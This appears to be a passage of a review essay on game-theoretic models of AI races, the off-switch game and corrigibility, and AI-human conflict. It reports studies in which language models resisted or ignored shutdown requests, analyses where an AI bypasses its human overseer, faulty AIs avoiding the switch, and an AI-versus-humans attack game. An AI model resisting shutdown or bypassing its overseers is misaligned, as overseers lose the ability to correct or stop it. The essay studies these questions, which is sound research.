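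Even clear evidence of what companies believe would not show that they are right. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that people can race when it is not in their interests. She compares AI developers to cities rushing to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Tan cites the acceleration of AI development in the United States and China as consistent with the model, but the acceleration could equally be a mistake, as could the pauses.

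A paused company's reaction to a rival that refused to pause would reveal more about which game they are playing. The company would start racing again in a stag hunt but stay paused in chicken.

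## When players imitate, or are real people or language models

The race models so far assume that developers work out their best responses and end up in equilibrium. Real developers might instead copy whatever worked for others, follow habits or misjudge the odds. Researchers have replaced these calculating players with simulated imitators, with people and with language models. Much of this work involves one computer scientist, The Anh Han, and uses closely related payoffs, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

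### Developers who copy success

The basic game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete for a prize B, which goes to the first to complete W rounds of work, or is split if they finish together. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, with s > 1. Each round also brings a smaller income b, which the two share in proportion to their speed. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and this risk is proportionally lower if it is unsafe only some of the time. A developer also loses its income for any round in which its unsafe work is discovered.

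A developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (starting safe, then copying the rival's last move). In a population of 100, developers race in pairs and compare their average earnings per round. The more another developer earns, the more likely a developer is to copy its strategy. At the paper's main setting, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round. Developers also occasionally switch strategy at random.

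When the prize is much larger than the income from all the rounds together, Han and colleagues call the race early. A developer's payoff per round, in units of B/W, is then roughly:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | s(1 − p) | 0.5s(1 − p) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety if safe developers earn more in a population split evenly between the two strategies, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they create three zones:

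- Above 78%, developers become safe by copying each other, so regulation is unnecessary.
- Between 33% and 78%, developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Regulation helps.
- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also pays developers best, so safety rules lower their average payoff.

Our own equilibrium calculation for the same payoffs gives a similar prediction. Universal unsafety is always an equilibrium, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival. Universal safety is also an equilibrium if p is at least 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Below 67%, imitation leads to universal unsafety, the only equilibrium. Between 67% and 78%, it still leads to universal unsafety, and above 78% it leads to universal safety.

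The conditional strategy makes no difference in an early race, because an unsafe developer that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead even if its rival copies it from then on. It works better in what Han and colleagues call a late race, where the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more. With b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and no risk of discovery, conditional developers outcompete unsafe ones if the risk is above 25%, while always-safe developers do so only above 64%. But two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 50%. Between 25% and 50%, imitation can therefore make developers more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there.

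In an early race, having more developers widens the range over which regulation is useful. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

### Who suffers from a setback

Regulation does harm in the lowest-risk zone partly because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. In their main model, a setback wipes out the unsafe developer's earnings but harms nobody else. That might fit a failed product launch, but not the disasters in the earlier race models, which hurt everyone.

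Suppose each setback also costs people outside the race h times the value of the prize. Two safe developers are then better for society if p is above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + 2h). With s at 1.5, the threshold falls from 33% to 11% if the outside harm equals the prize, and to 1.6% if it is ten times the prize. The developers' own payoffs don't change, so imitation still makes them unsafe at any risk below 78%. Regulation would therefore help over most of the range where Han and colleagues warn against it. (This calculation leaves out any benefit to outsiders from faster development.)

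Han and colleagues report that their results hold when developers share the setback, but their test extends the harm only to the safe rival, not to people outside the race. In an early race, that rival has already lost the prize, so the setback can take almost nothing more from it. In a late race, sharing the harm makes unsafe development more common because it lowers what safe developers earn against unsafe ones.

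The lowest-risk zone in an early race also depends on measuring earnings per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, so they earn more per round. If developers compare total earnings from a race instead, s drops out of the payoffs. By the same calculation, two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones at essentially any risk, and imitation favours safety when the risk is above 67%. Measuring earnings per round makes sense if developers can go straight on to another race, or if getting the technology early is valuable in itself, but it makes less sense for a race that happens only once.

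### Races on a network

In the model of Han and colleagues, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts developers on networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. The paper leaves out the conditional strategy.

On a square grid, the three zones hardly change, whether each developer has four neighbours or eight. The results do change on scale-free networks, in which most developers have few connections and a few hubs have very many. In early races, unsafe development becomes less common in the middle zone, although it doesn't disappear. In late races, unsafe development becomes more common where it benefits the developers, but sometimes also where it doesn't.

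A calculation with their payoffs suggests why hubs matter. If s is 1.5, the risk is 50% and the prize is worth 100 per round, a safe developer earns about 50 against a safe rival. An unsafe developer earns about 75 against a safe rival and 37.5 against an unsafe one. A hub with 40 neighbours takes part in 40 races, so it usually earns much more in total than a neighbour with only four, and its neighbours tend to copy it. Once all of them have copied it, a safe hub earns about 2,000 and an unsafe hub about 1,500, so unsafe hubs have a reason to copy safe ones.

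This advantage depends on adding up the payoffs from all of a developer's races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total by its number of neighbours, scale-free networks give nearly the same results as the grid. A safe hub that earns 50 per race then looks less successful than an unsafe neighbour that earns 75. Unequal connections therefore make a race safer only if the hubs can also win many separate prizes, which is impossible if the industry is racing to build a single decisive system.

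Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested what happens if some developers are permanently safe. In early races, a small minority of permanently safe hubs makes other developers much safer. In late races, making only the largest hub, one developer in 1,000, permanently safe is usually enough to make everyone safe, even where developers would earn more by taking risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest aiming regulation at a few influential participants. Their simulated population is probably a better guide to the wider AI industry than to the handful of companies building the most advanced systems.

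### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a two-player version of the game on people. The researchers recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant represented a company and had one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned points:

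| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From round five on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, each got 50. A winner or tied player could then lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

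If players can choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, their expected payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the dominant strategy, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, so everyone playing Safe is one of two equilibria.

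The researchers then added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, get half a step ahead and win with very little risk. With these four strategies, players always choose Unsafe in equilibrium at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe.

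A calculation made for this report shows that the prediction for 90% fails if players have more options. Against a rival that starts with Safe and then copies the player's moves, a player could choose Unsafe in round five and Safe in every other round. There is a 20% chance that the race ends in round five, in which case the player expects about 87 points instead of 55. If the race continues, the rival copies the Unsafe move and catches up, so the player has taken a small risk for almost no gain. Overall, the plan raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 61. The predicted switch from no safety at 60% to complete safety at 90% therefore results partly from allowing only four strategies.

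People's choices hardly changed with the risk. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The eight-point difference between the 10% group and the other two is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in a regression that accounts for the players' backgrounds and for the fact that paired players influence each other.

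People's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that is a rise from 50% to 70%. But some pairs may be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others. In a regression that allows for such differences, the comparable effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

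The experiment offers only weak support for the theory that players who fall behind gamble, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%. If players who are level choose Unsafe half the time, a player half a step behind chooses it 54% of the time and a player half a step ahead 46%. The effect is barely significant if the regression includes the player's first move, and not significant if it doesn't. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal. A better test would give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

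An imitation model can roughly reproduce how often people chose Unsafe, but only if imitation is very noisy. At the best-fitting setting, a player copies another who earns 10 points more only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. By symmetry, an even mixture of the four strategies would produce Unsafe moves half the time at every level of risk, which is already close to what people did. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people copy more successful players.

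### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played both companies in a race. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe, alongside the theoretical predictions. Each model played only ten races at each level of risk.

| Players | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
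| Equilibrium with four strategies | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation model with little noise | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five language models follows the equilibrium prediction. The three Gemini models become more careful as the risk rises, but much more gradually than the theory predicts. GPT-5-nano is careful even at a 10% risk, where Unsafe has the higher payoff.

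The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its average suggests that it also mostly chose Safe at 60%. If so, at each level of risk it made the choice that gives the higher payoff when both players make it, even though both players choose Unsafe in the four-strategy equilibrium at 60%.

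People and GPT-5.4-nano have similar averages, but their sequences of moves differ. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but a weak one for both GPT models.

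A model's choices also depend heavily on its instructions. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because a company could change a model's behaviour this much by rewording the prompt, it is hard to say what the model would do in a race.

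It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In another test, its later choices depended on which letter stood for Safe. A model may therefore rarely choose Unsafe because it misunderstands the game rather than because it is being careful.

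Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies increased.

For the same payoffs, if companies can only be always Safe or always Unsafe, universal safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 51% with two companies, 69% with three, 78% with four and 83% with five. Adding a third company should therefore matter most when the maximum risk is 60%, where universal safety is an equilibrium with two companies but not with three. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often with three companies than with two, and the increase was largest at 60%, where it was 35 percentage points. But it was also 27 points at 10% and 26 points at 90%, where a third company doesn't change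 whether universal safety is an equilibrium. Pham and colleagues warn that the two-company and larger races are not directly comparable, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and made the prompt longer.

### From the laboratory to companies

A laboratory game can test whether people behave as the equilibrium models assume, because the researchers set the payoffs. The participants in this experiment did not behave that way. Although they had read the rules and passed a comprehension test, they chose Safe more than a third of the time at 10%, where Unsafe was the dominant choice between the two fixed strategies. Real developers have to estimate payoffs that nobody knows, so the exact levels of risk in the equilibrium models are unlikely to be good forecasts.

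The experiment doesn't show that companies are equally indifferent to risk. The participants were individuals deciding alone, for a few pounds, in a game that took a few minutes. A company has advisers and much more time, and it could lose billions, so it may calculate better than the participants did. But it may also have managers who are rewarded for speed or who persuade each other that a danger is small. The experiment doesn't include any of these influences.

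The payoffs also leave out disasters that harm everyone, which are the subject of the earlier race models. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player can avoid the risk by losing on purpose. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player who chooses Safe once and then matches an Unsafe rival expects about 17 points, compared with 7 for a player who stays level by always choosing Unsafe. A company couldn't escape a disaster that harmed everyone by losing the race. The experiment therefore can't show how people weigh a danger to others, or how they would react if a rival's reckless system could harm them too.

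The researchers conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment varied only the risk. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved with less competition. A future experiment could randomly vary how much a player loses when a rival wins safely, to test whether enmity makes people less careful, as the race models predict.

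## Will an AI system that is unsure of human wishes accept being switched off?

The race models treat an AI system as a product that its developer controls. But a developer could lose control of its system, and the obvious safeguard is to switch the system off. A system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent that. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee gains by disabling its off switch.

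*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an AI's reason to resist being switched off can disappear if the AI is trying to satisfy a human but isn't sure what the human wants. If the human presses the switch, the AI has evidence that its plan was bad. Later papers have relaxed the assumptions behind this result one at a time.

### The game and its theorem

The AI has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The AI moves first and has three options:

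- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The AI and the human receive the same payoff, which is U if the AI takes the action and 0 if it is switched off. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring to the human is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0.

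The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is that with a rational human, the AI never does worse on average by deferring than by choosing its best alternative. If it thinks that U could be either positive or negative, it does strictly better. The first part takes two lines to prove:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0.
2. The expected value of max(U, 0) is therefore at least the expected value of U and at least 0.

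Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The theorem holds for any distribution of U, but Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that it depends on the AI maximising its expected payoff and being certain to update its beliefs correctly. For instance, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can refuse free information because the information might mislead it. This objection has little force if the human never errs, because deferring is then at least as good as the alternatives in every possible case, not just on average. Deferring therefore suits an agent with almost any attitude to risk. The AI also doesn't need to update its beliefs, because the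 human makes the decision. The objection matters more when the human's answer can be wrong or the AI can reconsider after hearing it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − q) − 0.4q, or 0.6 − q. The AI defers only if q is at most 0.4. If asking also reduces the value of deferring by c, perhaps because the human is slow to answer, the limit falls to 0.4 − c.

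The limit of 0.4 is also the AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same is true at other levels of confidence, as these calculations show:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |
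| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |

A more confident AI has less to gain by asking a human before it acts. At 95% confidence, it will bypass even a human who never makes mistakes if asking lowers its payoff by more than 0.05. If it is certain, it will bypass the human whenever there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this can be the right behaviour. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

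The limit depends on what the AI believes about gains and losses. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is then worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

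Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. By this report's calculation, Rob should still ask in the first case if he mishears either answer as the other up to 31% of the time. In the second case the limit is only 1.2%, even though he thinks there is a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel. A bad booking loses at most 10 and a good one can gain 90, so wrongly cancelling a booking usually does more harm than wrongly making one. The rule that the AI tolerates errors up to its own error rate therefore holds only when gains and losses are equally large.

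*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. The AI's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's error rate in each case. The AI bypasses the human if the good actions the human would wrongly block are worth more than the harm the human would rightly prevent. The paper's main formula has a misprint in the term for losses, but the last line of the proof is correct.

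Blocking good actions and approving bad ones therefore affect the AI's willingness to defer differently. In the example with values of +1 and −1, a human who never approves a bad action can block up to two-thirds of the good ones before the AI stops deferring. A human who approves everything gives the AI no reason to bypass the switch, because asking always has the same result as acting. But this human also prevents no harm, so an AI's willingness to defer does not by itself make it safer.

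Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and an AI whose belief about U is a bell curve. The AI's incentive to defer is then one term minus another. The first is the variance of the AI's belief multiplied by the average rate at which the human's approval rises with U. The second is the size of U's expected value multiplied by the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess.

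Suppose instead that the human misjudges U by a random amount that also follows a bell curve, and approves the action if it seems to be worth more than 0. If the AI expects U to be 1, with a standard deviation of 1, it defers as long as the standard deviation of the human's misjudgement is below 0.88. If the AI's standard deviation is only 0.5, the limit falls to 0.23. Greater certainty again makes the AI less tolerant of human error, although the equations differ. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that an AI facing a human of limited rationality won't defer unless it is uncertain.

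Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI becomes less useful if its designers make it as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety. Suppose the AI could know with 95% confidence that an action is good, but its designers have made it believe that the odds are even. If the human errs 10% of the time, the AI will ask the human before acting. At the true probability of 95%, asking is worth 0.85 on average, while acting without asking would be worth 0.90. In the paper's simulations, the loss is greater when the AI has more actions to choose from.

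The original game also ends after a single decision. Suppose switching the AI off would end its later work, which is worth F to the human. A rational human presses the switch only if the action would do more harm than the later work is worth, so the theorem still holds. A shortsighted human might press it whenever the action itself is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6(1 + F) and acting 0.2 + F, so the AI bypasses the human if F is above 1.

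Freedman and Gleave (2022) show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that small changes to any of three assumptions can stop the AI from deferring: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that asking the human carries no penalty. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework, in which an AI learns what a human wants by observing the human, and corrigibility means accepting correction. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The calculations above support this, because an AI with real doubts still defers to a human who rarely errs if the penalty for asking is small.

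### When the AI can learn elsewhere

In the original game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Suppose the AI in the first example can run a free test that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, while the human errs 10% of the time. If the test indicates the action is good, the AI becomes 97% sure of it and would ask the human only if the human's error rate were 3% or lower. If the test indicates the action is bad, there is still a 7% chance that it is good, but the human errs too often for asking to be worthwhile. The AI therefore acts when the test favors the action, switches itself off when it doesn't, and never asks the human.

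An AI system that is unsure of human wishes has an incentive to accept being switched off, and better evidence about those wishes can weaken that incentive. The theorem still holds for a human who never errs, because that person knows at least as much about U as any test can reveal. But real people do err, and developers want AI systems to learn what people want. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference depends on where the AI gets its information as well as on how well calibrated its confidence is.

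### When the AI has the wrong goal

An error in the AI's goal can remove the incentive to defer even if the human never errs and asking is free.

The AI can prefer to defer even if its payoffs differ from the human's. In the first example, let v be the value that the AI gives to the action when it is bad for the human. Deferring is worth 0.6 to the AI and acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4v, so the AI prefers to defer whenever v is negative. The incentive to defer is 0.4 when v is −1, as in the original game, and 0.1 when v is −0.25. An AI can therefore care much less about a harm than the human does and still defer, but it won't defer if it counts the harm as a benefit.

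*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such a reversal. An AI chooses between a safe route, worth 1 to the human, and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky route's value and tells the AI what to do. But in 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the AI's goal, so the AI counts the −50 as +54.

The faulty AI takes the risky route whatever the human orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so the human expects a loss overall. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to gain by continuing and to get nothing by stopping.

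The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the AI's beliefs about the human's payoff are correct. The faulty AI is uncertain whether the risky route is worth 2 or 54, but it never considers −50. Watching the human for longer wouldn't correct this.

Carey then tries several repairs. In one, programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, so the human can order the safe route and switch the AI off if it disobeys. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can find a path that avoids the point where the human could switch it off, the faulty version takes that path and the losses return.

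Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the reward is large, even an AI that works properly shuts down, which makes it useless. If the reward only matches what the AI expects to gain by continuing, small side effects of avoiding the switch determine what a faulty AI does. It lets the human switch it off if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a tiny benefit, such as freeing some computing power.

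A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* answers this kind of objection by pointing out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. But an off switch is supposed to work when other safeguards have failed, so Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

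### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They keep the assumptions that the human is rational, that the human and the AI share the same payoff, and that consulting the human does not lower it. They find that the AI may still do better by avoiding shutdown.

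In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code to do it. The AI can see whether this is legacy code or modern code, while only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

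If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code the AI has. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so the human agrees. Always asking is worth 1 overall.

The best plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. When the AI asks, the human knows the code is modern and agrees only if the version is 2.0. This plan is worth 1.75. The AI bypasses the human in half the cases because asking is its only way of communicating, and if it always asked, the human would learn nothing about the code.

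This result depends on what the AI can tell the human, what the human can find out independently, and the payoffs. If the AI could say which kind of code it had, always asking would be worth 2, the most that any plan can achieve. If the human independently found out the kind of code with probability k, always asking would be worth 1 + k, so it would be the best plan once k reached 75%. If running legacy code on version 2.0 had a payoff of -4 instead of -1, the AI would cancel legacy code by itself instead of running it. The AI bypasses the human only for actions that it expects to be good, given the information it has.

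Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to the human without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. In general, though, the AI does not always defer more often when the human learns more or when the AI knows less.

A second version of the file example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code, A and B:

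| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to ask and for the human to agree only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run code A without asking and to ask about code B, which the human rejects only on version 1.0. This plan is worth 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the AI always asked. The AI asks less often because the human's extra knowledge is more useful when a question is always about code B.

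Letting the AI tell the human more can also make it less likely to defer. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an AI that always defers will almost never do so once it can send one more type of message. If it can send enough different messages to describe everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. Letting the AI send a short status report might therefore make it defer less, even when letting it give a full explanation would not.

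In these games, more information or communication never lowers the payoff that the two players can achieve together, and an AI that avoids shutdown does so for the human's benefit. Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown is still a concern because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people want. A plan that maximises that payoff could then be a bad one, and the human would have lost the chance to stop it. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

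### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Developers could instead try to make deference a goal in its own right. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five separate goals in strict order of priority. Deference to the human and keeping the switch available rank above truthfulness, limited side effects and the task. Nayebi proves that such an AI accepts correction in the single-round game with private information.

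Putting deference first changes what the AI is trying to achieve, so this result doesn't contradict Garber and colleagues' result. In the first file example, an AI that always asked but couldn't explain its code would average 0.75 less than it would under the best plan. The guarantee also assumes that developers can give a real system these goals in this order, which is the kind of assumption that the programming error described by Carey breaks.

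*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under six conditions, an agent that prefers that nobody press its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button and not about the interference itself. An AI with a strong aversion to interfering would not meet this condition, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

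### Do language models behave like the AI in the game?

The AI in the off-switch game uses its belief about what the human wants to calculate which option is best. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to this calculation. A language model might accept shutdown simply because its training rewarded obedience. *The Veto Variable* attributes this idea to Christiano and calls it plausible, but warns that the obedience may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

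Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models usually, but not always, stop when the instruction is clear. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, in which three of the most capable often kept working on maths problems after a warning that they were about to be shut down. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of the three. DeepMind researchers found in a follow-up that the resistance disappeared when they told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

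In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of seven newer models' working sessions and similar material. Together, the models failed to comply in less than 4% of tests in each of three settings, although one model failed in nearly 12% of tests in one setting. Most models complied less often when they had no way to check who had sent the request. This fits the off-switch game, in which an AI has less reason to defer when the signal is less reliable, but it could also happen if the models had learned to distrust unverified instructions.

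Some models kept working even after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine, and their responses gave finishing the task as the reason. That looks more like Russell's coffee robot than an AI that treats the request as evidence about its task. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and many responses gave no reason.

Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read, and gave them no way to check the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen 3.8 27B, which ignored genuine requests most often in the same setting, stopped for none. An AI like the one in the game would estimate how likely each request was to come from someone who knew that the AI's action was bad. It would therefore have a reason to stop for its operator but not for text that anyone could have planted.

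## Would AI systems and humans do better to trade than to fight?

The AI in the off-switch game aims for whatever the human wants, so it can have a reason to defer to the human. An AI system with conflicting goals has much less reason to defer, and its owner has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) models this conflict and argues that the law could prevent it by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. The argument concerns systems roughly as capable as humans and doesn't depend on whether those systems are conscious.

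### From conflict to contracts

The model has two players, humans and AI systems. Attacking means disempowering the other side for good, and a human attack can be as simple as shutting a system down. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. The AI systems' payoffs come first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

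This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein stipulate the payoffs and argue only for their ranking. They assume that an attacker can gain the other side's resources, that attacks destroy some resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that two attacks destroy more than one. But these assumptions don't guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, a lone attack destroys a sixth of the 6,000 that peace would provide. If it destroyed more than half, the attacker would get less than the 3,000 it gets from peace, and the game would be a stag hunt, in which peace is an equilibrium without any new rights. They accept that the game could be a stag hunt or chicken, but choose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape.

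They first consider giving AI systems only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the systems work for them:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is now for humans to exploit and the AI to obey. But this outcome requires a payoff of more than 1,000 for the AI and more than 3,000 for humans, so their combined payoff must exceed 4,000. If a lone attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no protection of this kind could bring peace. Humans would also always gain by weakening the protection later, so the AI has little reason to trust it.

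Trade differs because it can benefit both sides. In a single deal, the payoffs to the buyer and the seller are:

| | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays, seller delivers** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the seller performs** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Only the buyer performs** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Neither performs** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

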